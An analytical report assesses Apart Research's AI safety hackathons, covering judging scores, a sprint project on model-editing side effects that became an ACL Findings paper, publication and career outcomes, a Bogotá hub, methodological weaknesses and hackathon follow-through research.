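Judges give each report three scores from 1 to 5, for impact and innovation, execution, and presentation. On the scale Schipper quotes, a 3 means "solid hackathon work", which is what Apart expects from a competent team in a weekend. A 5 is exceptional, and Apart expects at most 5 to 10 per cent of projects to earn one on any score. To get a 3 for execution, a team has to acknowledge the limitations of its work.

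Schipper judged eight of the 234 entries to the September 2026 sprint on AI incidents and gave these scores on a first reading:

| | Reports scoring 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Execution | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Presentation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.88 |

Six of the eight reports scored at least 3 for presentation, but only three did for execution. Schipper thought two of the eight were good and considered the batch normal for an event that required no background in the subject.

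Eight reports are a small sample, and Schipper's standard seems to have changed during scoring. The average presentation score rose from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four. When Schipper reread the first four, two of them deserved higher scores, though the later reports may also have been clearer. Schipper had taken precautions, such as asking the same questions of every report and writing down a reason for each score. Judges who don't do this could shift their standards just as much without noticing.

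### From a weekend report to a published paper

The best-documented success began at the November 2022 interpretability sprint. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher studied model editing, which changes a fact stored in a trained model without retraining the whole thing. They used ROME, a method that alters a single layer, to make a language model place the Louvre in Rome.

The edit had side effects. When the team prompted the model with "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome". The team called this a "loud fact", because any mention of the Louvre now made the model more likely to produce "Rome". ROME's developers had tested for side effects, but their test did not detect this one. The team proposed a harder test and predicted that it would reveal the problem. Nanda, who judged the event with Kran, called the project a clever minimal example and encouraged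 the team to publish it.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, built the harder test and ran it. They started from CounterFact, an existing set of 21,919 false statements, each with questions about related facts that an edit should leave alone. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers edit one false fact into the model, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". (Darrieux was a French actress.)
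2. They give it an unfinished sentence about someone else, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is".
3. They check whether the model still considers "French" more likely than "English". The share of sentences that pass is the model's score.
4. They repeat the test with the false statement placed in front of each sentence. This is the new part, which they called CounterFact+.

They tested three models. For the largest, GPT-J, the scores were:

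| Version of GPT-J | Old test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| Edited by simple fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| Edited with MEMIT, an extension of ROME | 82% | 40% | 42 |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |

The unedited model also scored 20 points lower on the new test, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. With that drop as a rough baseline, ROME's score fell by an extra 26 points, MEMIT's by 22 and fine-tuning's by only 5. MEMIT scored highest of the three on the old test and fine-tuning scored highest on the new one, although fine-tuning copes less well when someone rephrases the edited fact.

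These scores compare only two words, so they would miss an edit that also made "Vatican" more likely. The researchers therefore added a measure that covers every word *w* in the model's vocabulary:

Σ *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*) / *P\**(*w*))

Here *P* is the probability of a word before the edit and *P\** is its probability afterwards. The sum is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. It was about five times as high on the new test as on the old one for ROME, and about eleven times as high for MEMIT.

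The paper came out in July 2023 in the *Findings* of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. *Findings* publishes papers that pass review but don't get a place in the main proceedings. In the acknowledgements, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues confirm that they ran the first versions of the experiments at Apart's hackathon. They produced a convincing example and an untested prediction that weekend, and took about eight more months to turn them into a measured result.

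This team was unusual. Hoelscher-Obermaier had a doctorate in quantum optics, had worked as an AI engineer, and soon became Apart's co-director. Kran, who had helped judge the project, became a co-author of the paper.

### Other projects that went further

Alex Foote won a prize at the same sprint for a method for finding what a neuron in a language model responds to. Foote's program takes a text that strongly activates the neuron and removes words until it finds the shortest piece that still has a similar effect. It then swaps in likely alternatives for each word and checks whether the neuron still responds. According to Apart Research, this became a paper at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference, with Foote as lead author. It was probably a workshop paper, since Apart describes its ICLR papers from that year as workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted than main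 conference papers.

A sprint on failures among multiple AI agents produced 21 projects. Two led to workshop papers at NeurIPS, another major conference, and two contributed to a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had helped run the event. More recently, Apart has arranged for top teams to present posters at specialist workshops, as it did in Paris after its January 2026 sprint on manipulation. A poster lets experts see the work within weeks, but it is weaker evidence of quality than a reviewed paper.

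### How many projects become papers

JaimeRV counted 485 sprint reports and 22 peer-reviewed publications in November 2025, or one publication for every 22 reports. By October 2026, Apart Research reported over 1,700 projects and over 60 publications, or about one publication for every 28 projects.

Neither ratio gives the chance that a sprint project becomes a paper, for several reasons:

- **Some papers may not have started at a sprint.** Apart's best-known paper is DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, which earned a talk at ICLR 2025. JaimeRV lists it among Apart's research highlights but does not trace it to a sprint.
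- **The counts may cover different dates.** Apart Research had already given the figure of 22 publications in its mid-2025 appeal, so the November ratio may combine an old count of papers with a new count of reports.
- **The definition may have changed.** Apart doesn't describe the 60 publications as peer-reviewed, and they may include work by its own research staff.
- **Papers take time.** Many of the 1,700 projects were less than a year old, so some may still lead to publications.

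Sprints would look more productive than they are if the count included papers that began elsewhere or used a looser definition of a publication, and less productive if the count was out of date or some papers had yet to be published. Apart would need to follow every project from a given sprint for a year or two to get a reliable figure. The closest it has is from the multi-agent sprint, where 21 projects led to two papers, but Apart chose that sprint as an example of its success.

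### Effects on the people who take part

After the November 2022 sprint, Apart surveyed participants about their plans. The average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5 to 60 per cent. Only 28 of the roughly 70 people who had submitted a project answered. If the others hadn't changed their minds, the average rise would have been 3 points instead of 7.5. About a year later, Apart reported an average rise of 9.15 points in participants' stated chance of working on AI safety.

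The effect was probably smaller than these results suggest. People who enjoyed the weekend are more likely to answer a survey about it, and intentions stated just after an exciting event can fade. The participants also chose to come and were already considering the field. Without a similar group who did not attend, there is no way to tell how many would have become more interested anyway.

The jobs participants get are better evidence than their intentions. JaimeRV reports 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, including that of Sami Jawhar, who joined METR largely because of a sprint project. But the total includes people who spent months in the Fellowship, so it doesn't measure the effect of a weekend hackathon alone.

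A reviewer of Apart's 2023–24 funding request asked how anyone could know that the fellows wouldn't have done just as well without Apart. Apart replied that a first-author paper is close to essential for most research careers and that its fellows were less likely to produce one alone. It conceded that evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by" and relied on what the fellows believed.

### The Bogotá hub

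A hub in Bogotá, one of 17 local hubs at a 2026 sprint for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, shows how well newcomers can do. Its organiser was a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon. Of the 33 people who came on the first day, 25 submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research. They produced 11 of the sprint's 216 reports but won 4 of its 13 awards (two of the six winners and two honourable mentions).

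The awards somewhat overstate the hub's lead, because Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America. The judges' overall ranking is a better guide. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports ranked in the top fifth, compared with about two expected by chance. New Delhi had two of its 21 reports in the top fifth, where about four would be expected.

It is unclear why Bogotá did so well. The hub had expert mentors all weekend, and its organiser believed no other hub did. It also drew 179 applications, so those who came may have been unusually keen or able. Prepared materials probably don't explain the difference, since Apart ran the sprint centrally and teams elsewhere could presumably use the same ones.

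The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person and just over $310 per report. These figures exclude the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes, judging and online platform that Apart provided.

### Weak methods

Even winning projects can contain serious mistakes. Nanda thought Foote's project was "really awesome" but pointed out that the program also removed and replaced words that came after the one a neuron was responding to. The model processes text from left to right, so those later words could not have affected the neuron's response. The error made part of the method pointless but left the main idea intact.

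A project from the first language model event had a different problem. Its task was to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever the outcome. The prompt begins with solved examples in which every wise bet happens to win, so a model can learn the wrong rule. When the team added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, accuracy rose from 35 to 81 per cent, which the team took as evidence that reasoning in steps helps.

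But a reader pointed out that any added text might have helped by breaking the pattern set by the examples. The reader suggested adding the phrase to all the examples in one experiment and replacing it with a random string in another. If the random string had worked equally well, step-by-step reasoning would not have been the cause. Either experiment needed only a small change to the prompt, so the team could probably have run it that weekend if someone had suggested it in time.

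Sprint projects can be defended as pilots, meant to find out whether an idea deserves more work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, wrote on Manifund that Apart had helped test ideas quickly. Segerie is not neutral, since CeSIA co-ran the September 2026 sprint, but the loud facts project is a good example of a pilot that worked.

This defence is weaker when results circulate without their caveats. In its summary of the 2022 event, Apart listed the improvement from "Let's think step by step" as a finding and did not mention the missing experiments.

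Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, a guide for teams that wanted to continue, asked for what weekend reports tend to lack: a comparison with the most similar earlier work, more samples, an analysis of uncertainty and a discussion of limitations. But it warned that improving the method could make the project too big for the two weeks available. That is sensible advice if the experiment is sound, but a team with a flawed experiment would do better to fix it than to collect more samples.

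### The cost of reviewing

One judge would need 78 to 117 hours, or two to three weeks of full-time work, to read all 234 September entries once at twenty to thirty minutes each. Having a second judge read every report would double the total. For the April 2026 biosecurity sprint, the organisers expected 100 or more teams and planned a panel of more than 40 judges, according to the event outline by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues.

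This is a modest amount of time compared with the thousands of hours the teams put in, and written feedback is part of how participants learn. But the reviewers know the field well and could be doing their own research. Their time is easier to justify if each team gets specific criticism, such as Nanda's point about later words, than if it gets only a score.

### Abandoned projects

Most hackathon projects stop soon after the event. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed 592 projects from 73 ordinary hackathons. After the event, 35 per cent of teams changed their code again, but fewer than 4 per cent were still changing it five months later. Among 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018–19, 7 per cent had any activity after six months.

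*One-off Events?* (Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022) traced code from 22,183 hackathon projects. Teams wrote only about 9 per cent of the code files in their projects during the event, and much of the rest came from existing packages and frameworks. About a third of the new code later appeared in other projects, even though the teams surveyed had little intention of continuing their projects and had done little to encourage others to use their work.

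These figures may not apply to Apart's sprints, where the main product is a report. A team that answers its question, publishes the report and never touches the code again hasn't abandoned its project. A negative result can also save other people time if they can find it and trust the method.

The format may also influence what teams choose to do. In a study included in the thesis *How Game Jams and Hackathons Accelerate Design Processes* (2022), Jeanette Falk Olesen, Nicolai Brodersen Hansen and Kim Halskov found that designers at a hackathon focused on the event itself and not on the wider context when making design decisions. If research teams behave similarly, they will favour questions they can finish and present by Sunday night, even if the answers are not needed.

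### Many small projects or fewer deep ones

Apart could instead spend its money supporting fewer people for longer. JaimeRV answers that sprints are meant to have "a wide entry and a narrow exit", so that the more expensive help goes to the most promising teams. Sprints can also find people who would be missed by a programme that selects on credentials, and the Bogotá results lend this some support.

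But this approach depends on picking the right teams. Most of Schipper's scores were between 2 and 4, so a shift of three quarters of a level could easily decide which of two similar teams gets invited to continue. Having several judges score each report would help but would require more reviewing. Apart could also check whether high-scoring teams go on to do better research than teams that just miss an invitation.

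Each additional project may also bring fewer new ideas. Apart Research's 2025 appeal named "diminishing returns on novelty" among the risks to its hackathon model. Its remedy was to stay in close contact with AI labs and safety organisations and move quickly to neglected topics. The growth in project numbers doesn't show whether this has worked, because 1,700 reports could contain many versions of the same few experiments.

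### The missing comparison

None of this evidence isolates the effect of starter code or idea lists. In the closest result, Nolte and colleagues found that teams that had worked on their code before a hackathon had 2.12 times the odds of continuing in the first days after it. For a team with a 30 per cent chance of continuing, that would mean a rise to about 48 per cent. But these teams had prepared their own code, and they may have been more committed from the start. Preparation also had no clear link with whether a project lasted for months.

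Apart could test its materials directly by giving a kit to a random half of the teams at a sprint and having judges score the reports without knowing which teams had it. If execution scores vary about as much as Schipper's did, 234 entries would probably be enough to detect a difference of about a third of a level. The hardest part would be keeping teams from sharing the kit. Apart would also need to give the other teams something useful or release the kit to everyone after the event.
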